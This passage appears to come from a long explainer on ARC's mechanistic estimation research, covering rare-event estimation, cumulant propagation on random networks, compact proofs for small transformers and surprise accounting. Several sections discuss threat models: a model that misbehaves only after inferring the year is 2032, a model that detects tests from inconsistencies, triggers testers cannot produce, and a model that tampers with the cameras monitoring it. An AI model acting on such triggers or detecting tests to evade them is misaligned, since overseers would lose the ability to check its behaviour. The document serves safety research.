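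Matolcsi doubts that anyone can reliably distinguish the two. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. An explainer that gets credit for deeper explanations could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

One reply is that training already has to determine which facts a network memorises and which it derives. Gradient descent, the usual training method, does this as it adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. An explainer that followed the same process could take as given only what the network memorised. Matolcsi answers that training only has to produce good predictions, whereas the explainer would also have to expose deception, even when doing so made the explanation no simpler and no better at predicting the data.

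Winer treats the data and the model differently. He thinks developers can safely use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, because nobody has optimised the world to fool them, except where someone has tampered with the data. Gradient descent has optimised the model to look good, so developers need to understand the model mechanistically. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, developers could estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output from its weights. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this problem, and real text is far more complicated than a bell curve.

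### Triggers that are hard to include

Low-probability estimation matters because an event that is rare in testing can become common later. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news from 2032, but a capable model might detect the test from inconsistencies.

Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't get right, such as the president's name. Most of the resulting documents would be unconvincing, but a few might fool the model. An estimator might then find a non-zero probability of catastrophe without anyone producing a convincing document. For example, it might detect that three neurons each check one detail and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

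Matolcsi, in *Low Probability Estimation*, doubts that this would work. He thinks it is very hard to describe a distribution of realistic inputs that might trigger bad behaviour when nobody can name a single input that would. A model could also behave badly only on a trigger that testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any distribution that testers can write down gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behaviour would then be so small that training the model to reduce it would probably have no effect.

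Hilton's talk offers a possible way round this kind of problem. Testers might define a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs that a given hash function turns into a long string of zeros", even if they can't produce an example. An estimator that works from structure might be able to use the condition directly. Nobody has built such an estimator, and Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the RSA-2048 problem but has no proposed solution.

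Estimates for ordinary use have a different problem, because they depend on correlations between properties of prompts that the network's weights might not show. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and testers see each property twice in 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with a probability of eight in a trillion. But unkind prompts may often be untrue as well, which would make the probability higher.

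According to Matolcsi, ARC usually answers that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself knows. He finds this reasonable for catching a model that plans to cause harm, but not for predicting accidental misbehaviour, because a model usually doesn't know how often it will misbehave by accident. He also says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what "what the model knows" means when it doesn't refer to an explicit plan.

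The early experiments partly support his doubts. Hilton reports that, on transformers with one to four layers, the best method based on the network's internals beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling. Matolcsi counts this as a negative result for ARC. But the method used only the last hidden layer, so the result is weak evidence about estimators that would analyse the whole network.

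### What ARC has yet to define

ARC lacks definitions of both "mechanistic" and "structure". Winer, writing for himself and not for ARC as a whole, says ARC has no list of the kinds of structure a network can have, no good way to write them down, and no full account of how G should use them.

In 2025, ARC suggested that π could be a compressed version of θ. The idea is that any structure that would mislead an estimator also allows a shorter description of the parameters. If so, ARC could look for an estimator that works on all parameters that can't be compressed, and apply it to the compressed version of the rest. ARC was unsure whether an explainer could find the compressed version as fast as training finds θ.

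Winer still thinks compression is the best guess, but the shortest description may take too long to use. The network AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, without human examples. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, but running it would mean repeating the training. Winer suggests π might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

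A related idea from Wu and colleagues is to treat trained weights as a structured part, selected by training, plus a random part. They leave the details to future work, and they list both trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems.

ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, for example because the model has tampered with the cameras that monitor it. Winer says nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work.

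He calls many of his thoughts on structure "half-baked" and says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks finding good toy examples would be very valuable, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

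## Random networks: an estimator that beats sampling

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published an algorithm that reads such a network's weights and estimates its average output without running the network on any input. On wide, shallow networks, it needs far less arithmetic than sampling to reach the same accuracy. This result is the best evidence so far for the matching sampling principle, but it covers only an easy case, because a random network has no learned structure for an explanation π to describe and the estimator therefore doesn't need one.

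### A network with two hidden units

Let x be a standard Gaussian, and take the network

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(-x), output = ReLU(h1 - h2)

Since h1 - h2 always equals x, the output is ReLU(x), and its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

An estimator that goes through the network one layer at a time doesn't use this shortcut. It can compute that h1 and h2 each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If it treats them as independent, h1 - h2 has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it also treats h1 - h2 as normally distributed, it estimates the average output as √0.682 × 0.399, or about 0.329, which is 17% too low.

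But h1 and h2 are not independent. One is zero whenever the other is positive, so their product is always 0 and their covariance is 0 - 0.399^2, or -0.159. Including the covariance raises the variance of h1 - h2 to 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the estimate becomes 0.399. This estimate is exact only because h1 - h2 has a normal distribution here.

### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants of a distribution. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three variables' deviations from their means. If all three are the same variable, it measures how lopsided that variable's distribution is. The formulas get longer at higher orders. Every cumulant from the third order up is zero for a Gaussian, so a list of cumulants describes a distribution as a Gaussian plus corrections.

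This suits wide random networks because each unit sums many weakly related numbers, and by the central limit theorem such sums are close to Gaussian. For example, ReLU(x) has a skewness (a scaled third cumulant) of 1.64, while the average of 256 independent copies has a skewness of 0.10.

Cumulants are easy to follow through a weighted sum. The activation function is harder, and for this Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a series of polynomials. Cutting the series short gives the best approximation of that degree for a Gaussian input, measured by average squared error. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian z, the series begins

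ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z^2 - 1) - 0.017(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3)

These polynomials have a convenient property. If two units receive standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the average product of two different polynomials, one applied to each input, is zero. The covariance of the two ReLU outputs is then

ρ/4 + ρ^2/(4π) + ρ^4/(48π) + ...

The first term is a good approximation only when ρ is small:

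| correlation of the inputs | first term | exact covariance |
|---|---|---|
| -1 (the two units above) | -0.250 | -0.159 |
| 1/16 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 |
| 1 (a unit with itself) | 0.250 | 0.341 |

In a random network of width n, two units typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, so the first term is nearly enough. On the two-unit network, the first term alone would give an average output of 0.434, which has half the error of assuming independence.

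### The algorithm

Wu and colleagues call the method cumulant propagation. It takes a maximum order K and has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. These are independent standard Gaussians, so each variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each activation function, use the Hermite expansion to estimate the cumulants of the outputs, up to order K.
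4. At the last layer, return the estimated means.

With K = 1, this takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice. With K = 2, it tracks the full covariance matrix, which at width 256 and four hidden layers takes as much arithmetic as several hundred runs.

Step 3 needs a correction when a cumulant involves the same unit more than once. A variance is the covariance of a unit with itself, so ρ = 1, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true value is 0.341. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues avoid it by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, which lets them calculate Gaussian variances exactly. When K is odd, they also track one extra sum from the next order up. For K = 1, this is the sum of the variances, which the algorithm needs to account for how far the units spread around their means. When they removed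 both corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the algorithm did worse than sampling.

The general method is not new. Christiano and colleagues described a form of cumulant propagation in 2022, and Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues with using means and covariances to train small image classifiers in the same year. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC found the two corrections only after it made beating sampling its goal. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are the fully connected networks discussed throughout.)

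High-order cumulants take a lot of computation because there are so many of them. At width 256, there are about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering separately. But from the third order up, the highest-order table can be built from smaller ones, so the algorithm can work directly on those instead. This "factorized" version gives the same answer with roughly n times less work when n is large.

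### Two theorems about growing width

Theorem 5.1 of the paper concerns networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the width, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The tolerance ε may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Under these conditions, the theorem bounds the basic algorithm's squared error, averaged over the random weights, by O(ε^2) and its running time by O(n^2/ε^2). Here O means "at most a constant times", and the constant can depend on the depth.

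Sampling takes the same time, since each of its 1/ε^2 runs takes about n^2 multiplications per layer. If ε^2 is at most about 1/n^2, the factorized algorithm takes only O(n/ε^2) time, which is n times faster (Theorem 5.2).

Both results come from the same trade-off. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/n^K and takes about n^(K+1) steps in the basic version. Suppose n is 1,000 and the target squared error is one in a million. Ignoring constant factors, K = 2 is enough and takes 10^9 steps, while sampling takes a million runs of a million steps each, or 10^12. If the target is slightly stricter, K has to be 3. The basic version then takes 10^12 steps and loses its advantage, but the factorized version still takes 10^9.

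The theorems are compatible with the #P-hardness of exact averages. Recovering a count by rounding needs an error below 2^-(n+2), and the theorems don't cover tolerances that shrink exponentially. The error in the theorems is also an average over random weights. A random draw would almost never produce the weights of a network that encodes a formula, so the algorithm can fail on such a network without affecting the average much.

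The running times assume that no method uses faster matrix multiplication algorithms such as Strassen's. The theorems also don't apply to ReLU, because it is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to ReLU with more work, and they use it in their experiments.

### Tests up to width 256

Wu and colleagues tested random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They ran each network on 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs to get nearly exact averages for comparison. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications.

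At width 256, the factorized versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling when they included fourth-order cumulants. The method is exact with one hidden layer because the closed form given earlier applies.

Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement to sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws would, made sampling at most about ten times better. This is a useful check, because beating plain sampling would be less impressive if quasi-Monte Carlo did equally well.

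The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grew, as the theorems predict. In narrow networks, though, a higher K could make the estimate worse. The method also worked for tanh and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For these functions, Wu and colleagues calculate the one-dimensional Gaussian averages by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points, which they acknowledge is arguably not mechanistic.

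The advantage is smaller when measured by running time. On graphics processors, the algorithms still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but ARC says they are often slower overall. The Python code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it handles inefficiently. It also repeats work, because the covariance of units 3 and 7 is the same as that of units 7 and 3, and higher-order cumulants repeat many more times. The published FLOP counts leave out this repetition, so for the largest calculation in the basic fourth-order version, they include less than a sixth of the operations the program performs. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap, but they haven't written it.

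### Rare events

Matching sampling is not enough for rare catastrophes, so the test on rare events matters more for ARC's plan. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3.

Small departures from a Gaussian shape affect tail probabilities much more than ordinary averages. A standard Gaussian variable z exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If z is given a skewness of 0.1, the first correction in the Hermite series raises this probability to about 0.0019, an increase of more than 40%. The same correction leaves the average of ReLU(z) unchanged.

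The test used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, counting the threshold as one. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as many FLOPs as 5,695 random runs. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, sampling that many runs typically gives an error ten times the true probability. Always guessing 0 gives an error equal to the true probability, and the algorithm's error was under 30% of the true probability.

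Wu and colleagues also tried estimating the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input from random runs, then calculating the probability from those estimates. This was better than guessing 0 but worse than calculating the cumulants from the weights. Cumulant propagation did better than all the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695. For rarer events, no method was much better than guessing 0.

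ARC needs this kind of gain for its plan. But this event is a favorable case, because the threshold's input is a sum of many terms, and a few numbers describe its distribution well. A combination lock that opens on one input in a million also produces a rare event, but low-order cumulants might not reveal it.

### Training on the estimates

A developer could also use the estimates for training. The estimated loss changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it without any sample inputs. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a student network with eight units per layer to imitate a random teacher network with sixteen. They treated the two as one network that receives the same input twice, and used the means and covariances of the outputs to estimate their average squared difference.

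This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar number of FLOPs per step. One possible reason is that the student stops being random as it trains, so the method's guarantees no longer apply. Another is that cumulant propagation can make a similar error at every step, and these errors add up, whereas sampling errors in separate steps are unrelated and partly cancel.

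Training on estimates could be worthwhile even if it is no faster, because it might reduce the risk of disasters that never occur among the training samples. The student–teacher experiment didn't test whether it does.

### Random half-spaces and formulas

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that similar methods could compete with sampling on random half-spaces, random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices. ARC has since explained the approach in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* and released the internal notes behind it. A full paper may follow.

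Each of these problems is to find the average of a product of many random factors. The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average.

The half-space problem asks how likely a random point is to be on the positive side of each of k random planes through the origin. This is the probability that all k units in a random ReLU layer are on. For two planes, assuming the units are independent gives 1/4. If the units' inputs have a correlation of 0.1, the true probability is 0.2659. ARC's method approximates each unit's on/off function by a polynomial. The simplest choice is 1/2 + 0.399z, where z is the unit's input, scaled to have variance 1. Averaging the product of two such polynomials gives 1/4 + 0.159 × 0.1, which is also 0.2659 to four digits. With more planes, ARC multiplies the running product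 by the next on/off function and replaces the result with its best low-degree approximation. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for planes drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution, or for planes chosen by training.

For random formulas, the average is the fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause. ARC says its methods for half-spaces and for formulas with three-part clauses match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. But matching sampling on random formulas is often easy. For example, a random assignment satisfies 400 random clauses with probability about 10^-23, so sampling would almost certainly return 0. An estimator that always returned 0 would do just as well, even though it wouldn't show whether the formula is satisfiable.

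Other researchers have aimed for relative error, which is much more informative. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) reviews algorithms that count or sample satisfying assignments of random formulas with k parts per clause. For arbitrary formulas, approximate counting becomes hard, under standard assumptions, once each variable appears in roughly 2^(k/2) clauses. For random formulas, algorithms can handle a number of clauses per variable within a factor polynomial in k of the number at which solutions disappear. Randomness therefore makes even relative error achievable for many formulas. These results describe how the limits grow with k, so they are less informative about formulas with three parts per clause.

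### Permanents: when random instances are still hard

The permanent of an n × n matrix is n! times the average of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. If every entry of a 10 × 10 matrix is randomly 1 or -1, there are 3,628,800 such products, each equal to 1 or -1, and no two are correlated. Their average therefore typically differs from zero by about 1/√3,628,800, or 0.0005. An estimator that always returns 0 for this average has that same typical error, while averaging a thousand randomly chosen products is typically off by about 0.03.

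ARC listed this among its solved problems in 2025 and now says that matching sampling on it is "trivial". The permanent is typically around 1,900 or -1,900, and the estimate of 0 gives no information about its size or sign.

Random matrices of 0s and 1s are harder, because their products are correlated. ARC says its method for these is even further behind sampling than its other methods are. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized algorithm that estimates the permanent of any matrix with no negative entries to within any chosen relative error in polynomial time. The conjecture that mechanistic estimators can match every other method implies that one can match this algorithm.

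Computing permanents exactly can be as hard for random matrices as for the worst ones. Richard Lipton showed this in 1991 for arithmetic modulo a prime p, where every number is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Suppose a program gives the right permanent for nearly all matrices with entries from 0 to p - 1, and we want the permanent of a particular n × n matrix A on which it might fail. We choose a random matrix R and ask the program for the permanents of

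A + R, A + 2R, ..., A + (n + 1)R

If p is larger than n + 1, each of these matrices is completely random on its own, so the program is probably right about all of them. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A. The same trick recovered an exact count from networks with gentle ramps.

The matrix in the earlier example has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0). If p = 11 and R has rows (3, 5) and (7, 4), the three permanents are 2, 9 and 0 modulo 11. The quadratic through them equals 3 × 2 - 3 × 9 + 0 = -21 at t = 0. This is 1 modulo 11, which matches the permanent of the original matrix.

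This works reliably only if the program fails on fewer than about one matrix in 3(n + 1). All n + 1 answers are then right at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure with new choices of R makes the result more certain. A fast program this accurate would give a fast method for every matrix, including those that encode #P-hard counting problems.

Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proved a similar result in 2011 for computing the exact permanents of matrices with complex Gaussian entries. They conjectured that even estimating these permanents to within a small relative error is #P-hard. Lipton's reduction shows that random instances aren't always easy, just as noise on the weights doesn't always make exact verification easy, but it doesn't establish how hard exact averages are for random ReLU networks. Wu and colleagues' result depends on both the random weights and allowing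 additive error.

### Deep, narrow and structured networks

The estimator's most obvious weakness on random networks is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 4 for K = 2 and by 16 for K = 4. The test results roughly follow this pattern. Sampling's relative accuracy depends only on the number of runs, and nobody yet knows how to match it when the depth grows in proportion to the width.

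ARC is looking for better methods through a public contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the second uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). The computing limit in each phase allows about 65,000 ordinary runs. Submissions for the second phase close on 17 October 2026. Published entries may reveal little about the best methods. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by one entrant, reports that one team found 864 submissions that scored better than its own, almost all without a public description. A high score also might not mean that a method is mechanistic, because a method that chooses test inputs cleverly could score well too.

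The theorems let the width grow as the permitted error shrinks, which keeps the neglected cumulants small. In a narrow network of fixed width, these cumulants may be too large to neglect, and adding higher orders doesn't always help. Matching sampling at every level of precision is an open problem for such networks, and for networks whose random weights are correlated or not Gaussian.

Training can cause a different failure by creating relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose two units output 1 or -1 at random and a third outputs their product. Every pair is uncorrelated. A later unit that computes ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 - 2) outputs 1 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1/4. An estimator that uses only means and covariances treats the sum as a Gaussian with variance 3 and gets about 0.107. Tracking third-order cumulants would reveal the relationship, but a similar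 pattern could involve ten units. At width 256 there are about 10^24 tenth-order cumulants, too many to calculate when only one of them might matter.

ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since training starts from random weights. The inductive step would be an explainer that follows training and identifies which high-order cumulants the estimator must track. ARC doesn't have an algorithm for this step and expects it to be much harder than the base case. Networks chosen by an adversary present the same difficulty.

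## Trained networks: proofs, estimates and the smallest unexplained cases

Random networks have no learned structure, so researchers need trained ones to show that explanations are useful. They have used explanations of small trained networks to prove that a network is accurate and to estimate how often it gives a rare output. Most of these networks solve toy problems, and all are small enough to check some other way.

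### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use a mechanism called attention to weight the items in a sequence. Each of the 151 has one attention layer and no ReLU units. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

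The networks all work in much the same way. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a number 5 larger than another gets about 480 times as much. The network then raises the scores of the numbers it attends to, so the largest number usually scores highest. This copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only about one sequence in 7,000 has all four numbers that small.

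A proof here has two parts. One is a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and the other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs, which use the explanation to different degrees:

| method | operations | guaranteed accuracy |
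|---|---|---|
| run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% (exact) |
| check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| bound parts of the network separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| the same, without a trick for shared variables | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second method needs four million times less computation than the first. It works because attention takes a weighted average. For example, the network outputs 20 on the sequence 9, 20, 14, 17 if it outputs 20 on every sequence that ends in 17 and contains only 20, 17 and at most one of 9 and 14. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers, and it can reuse most of its arithmetic between them.

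The third method avoids even these combinations by taking the worst case for each part of the network separately. This loses accuracy because the worst cases may contradict each other. Suppose two parts both depend on a number y, and contribute 0 and 10 when y = 1 but 10 and 0 when y = 2. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving whatever depends mainly on y from the second part to the first before taking the minimums. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy, from 34.9% to 70.2%.

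### Errors with no pattern

The proofs get looser because the explanation is only approximately right. The table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers mostly follows one pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. But the weaker patterns aren't zero, and a proof has to bound their effect.

The table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to save work by replacing each matrix with its dominant pattern and bounding the four leftover errors. The errors behave like noise and have little combined effect, but the proof must allow for all of them reinforcing each other. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the guarantee was useless. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors have little effect, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that multiplication.

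In another part of the network, a crude bound on the leftover errors reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small.

This supports ARC's objection that proofs must account for every incidental interaction, and it happened in a network with only one layer. However, nobody trained these networks to make proofs easier. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, so training for this property might help.

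Even the 95.3% guarantee is too weak for many safety purposes, because it allows an error rate about 60 times the actual one. ARC heuristically estimated the accuracy of the same kind of network by following the reasoning of the second proof but estimating the leftover errors instead of bounding them. This estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs' bounds, but it isn't guaranteed to be correct.

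### A verifier that reads an explanation

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier that takes an explanation π as a separate input. The networks it checks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and learn to combine shuffles of five objects. Each network receives two shuffles, x and y, and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

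The explanation is geometric. Five points can be spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions, and every shuffle of the points is then a rotation or reflection of the sphere. A typical circuit in the network has at least one hidden unit for each ordered pair of points, or 25 in all. When the units' outputs are added up, the score of a candidate answer z depends only on the combination

x^-1 z y^-1

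where x^-1 is the shuffle that undoes x. This combination leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer. The right answer therefore beats the others by the same margin for every x and y, and checking one input is enough to check all 14,400.

Real networks follow this pattern only approximately, so the verifier has four steps:

1. Use π, which labels each hidden unit with its geometric role, to build an idealised network that follows the pattern exactly.
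2. Run the idealised network once to find the margin.
3. For each pair of shuffles, bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Return the fraction of pairs for which the margin is larger than this bound.

The verifier is sound, because the fraction it returns never exceeds the true accuracy, even if π is wrong. A bad π usually gives an idealised network far from the real one, which makes the bound useless.

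Wu and colleagues tested the verifier on 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. In theory the saving grows in proportion to the number of shuffles, but at this size it is only about a factor of three. About half of the networks got bounds near 100%, with 45% of all networks getting at least 95%, and most of the others got 0%.

Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did differ from the explanation. Some lacked units for certain pairs of points. In others, the units didn't share a direction as the explanation says they should, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights, as if training had got stuck. The verifier was right not to certify them using this π. The NP-against-coNP argument gives reason to expect such gaps in coverage from sound checkers in general, but the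 cause here is an incomplete explanation rather than a complexity barrier.

The running time also leaves out the work of finding the explanation. Two earlier groups had proposed different explanations for the same kind of network. Wu and colleagues turned one of these into a verifier, and it gave a bound of 0% on every network. The earlier researchers had supported that explanation by testing how changes to parts of the network affected it, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same tests on a network that the explanation could not fit. A tight bound is therefore much better evidence for an explanation than these tests were. A loose bound is weaker evidence against one, since the looseness may come from how the explanation was converted into a proof.

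A related explanation covers networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number. According to Wu and colleagues, Chun Hei Yip and others showed in 2024 that the ReLU units in such a network approximate an integral, much as a sum of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. They used this approximation to bound the network's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without trying every input.

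### Rare outputs in small language models

Proofs like these give no information about failures that are much rarer than the slack in their bounds. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities this small without proof. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. They estimated the probability of a harmless event, in which the network ranks one chosen token (a word or piece of a word) highest out of a vocabulary of 48,262.

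The inputs were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens, of eight kinds, including hexadecimal digits, English words and pieces of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each network on 2^32 (4.3 billion) inputs of each kind to measure the true probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could use about 2^16 (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target token even once. For the rarest tokens, even the measured probabilities are rough, because a token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

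Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. Suppose an event happens exactly when the first token is "zebra", which has a probability of one in a million. A tester can draw inputs whose first token is "zebra" half the time, and count each occurrence of the event as 0.000002 instead of 1. The average is then about 0.5 × 0.000002, which is the correct one in a million, and a few dozen runs are enough to estimate it. The first method uses gradients to decide which tokens to make more common at each position. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target, so it can also find combinations, such as the last two tokens being the same.

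The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary runs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the activations in the network's last hidden layer, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial records, and sorting lets the program count those that would produce the target without checking each one. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent.

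Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. QLD did better than the bell curve, which was barely better than always guessing the best constant. The first importance sampling method did better on smaller networks and the second on larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger networks respond more to combinations of tokens.

Importance sampling probably did best because gradients show which tokens raise the target's score, which makes these events easy to search for. Wu and Hilton point out that it would fail on a network that computed the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, because nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output. Treating the outputs as random still gives each one a probability of about 2^-256. In the talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton says that the extrapolation methods fitted bell curves to the bulk of the scores and missed the tails,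 where rare events happen, and that most of QLD's benefit came from splitting the records in two.

### A different ranking

The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's loss is

p/q - ln(p/q) - 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets only 1.4. An estimate of 0 gets an infinite loss. Many methods often returned 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

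Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that a developer would not know these probabilities. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is 0. For the rarest events, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned 0.

They also tested a new method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies the survivors, makes small random changes to the copies and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the survival rates. If half survive each round, thirty rounds are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

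When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat it, because QLD tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophes might prefer that bias, though it could lead to many false alarms.

These results are more favorable to methods that use the network's internals than Wu and Hilton's ranking was. But neither QLD nor the new method is mechanistic by Winer's rule. Both estimate the distribution of activations from sampled inputs and assume that it also holds for unseen inputs. Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. Both methods also use only the last hidden layer.

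Wu and Hilton value extrapolation partly because training could lower an estimate made from activations without finding any input that triggers the event. Lowering an importance sampling estimate means finding such inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Their setting is still far from a real risk, because harmful behaviour usually unfolds over many tokens, and a developer could block a single dangerous token.

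### Counting surprises

An accurate estimate doesn't show that an explanation is complete, since it may be accurate by luck. For this ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence is left once someone has the explanation. The unit is the bit, the surprise of a fair coin landing heads, and an event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits. The total has two parts:

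total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first part counts everything the explanation needed to turn out a certain way. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, whose two halves feed into one final gate. The circuit looks random but outputs "true" on all 256 inputs. Each row of the table adds an observation to the row above:

| what the explanation points out | explanation | behaviour | total bits |
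|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| the "not" gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| each "and" in one half matches an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip, and the total surprise is 256 bits. An "or" gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the surprise falls to 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of "not" gates raises the probability of "true" to 78%, which saves 15.08 bits but takes 15 bits to describe. The pattern becomes useful only with the last observation, because together they show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, just as "not a or not b" is the negation of "a and b", so one of the halves must always be true.

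A proof has a similar trade-off between its length and the tightness of its bound, but surprise accounting measures both parts in the same unit, bits. By this measure, there is no reason to expect a better explanation if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that produced the behaviour. A lookup table might then be the best explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts. To get this total in practice, a person has to list the checks the explanation required, which is manageable for a small circuit but much harder for a large network.

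### Networks with a few hundred parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. At each step, each hidden unit applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the new number and the hidden units' previous values. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the task is to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights.

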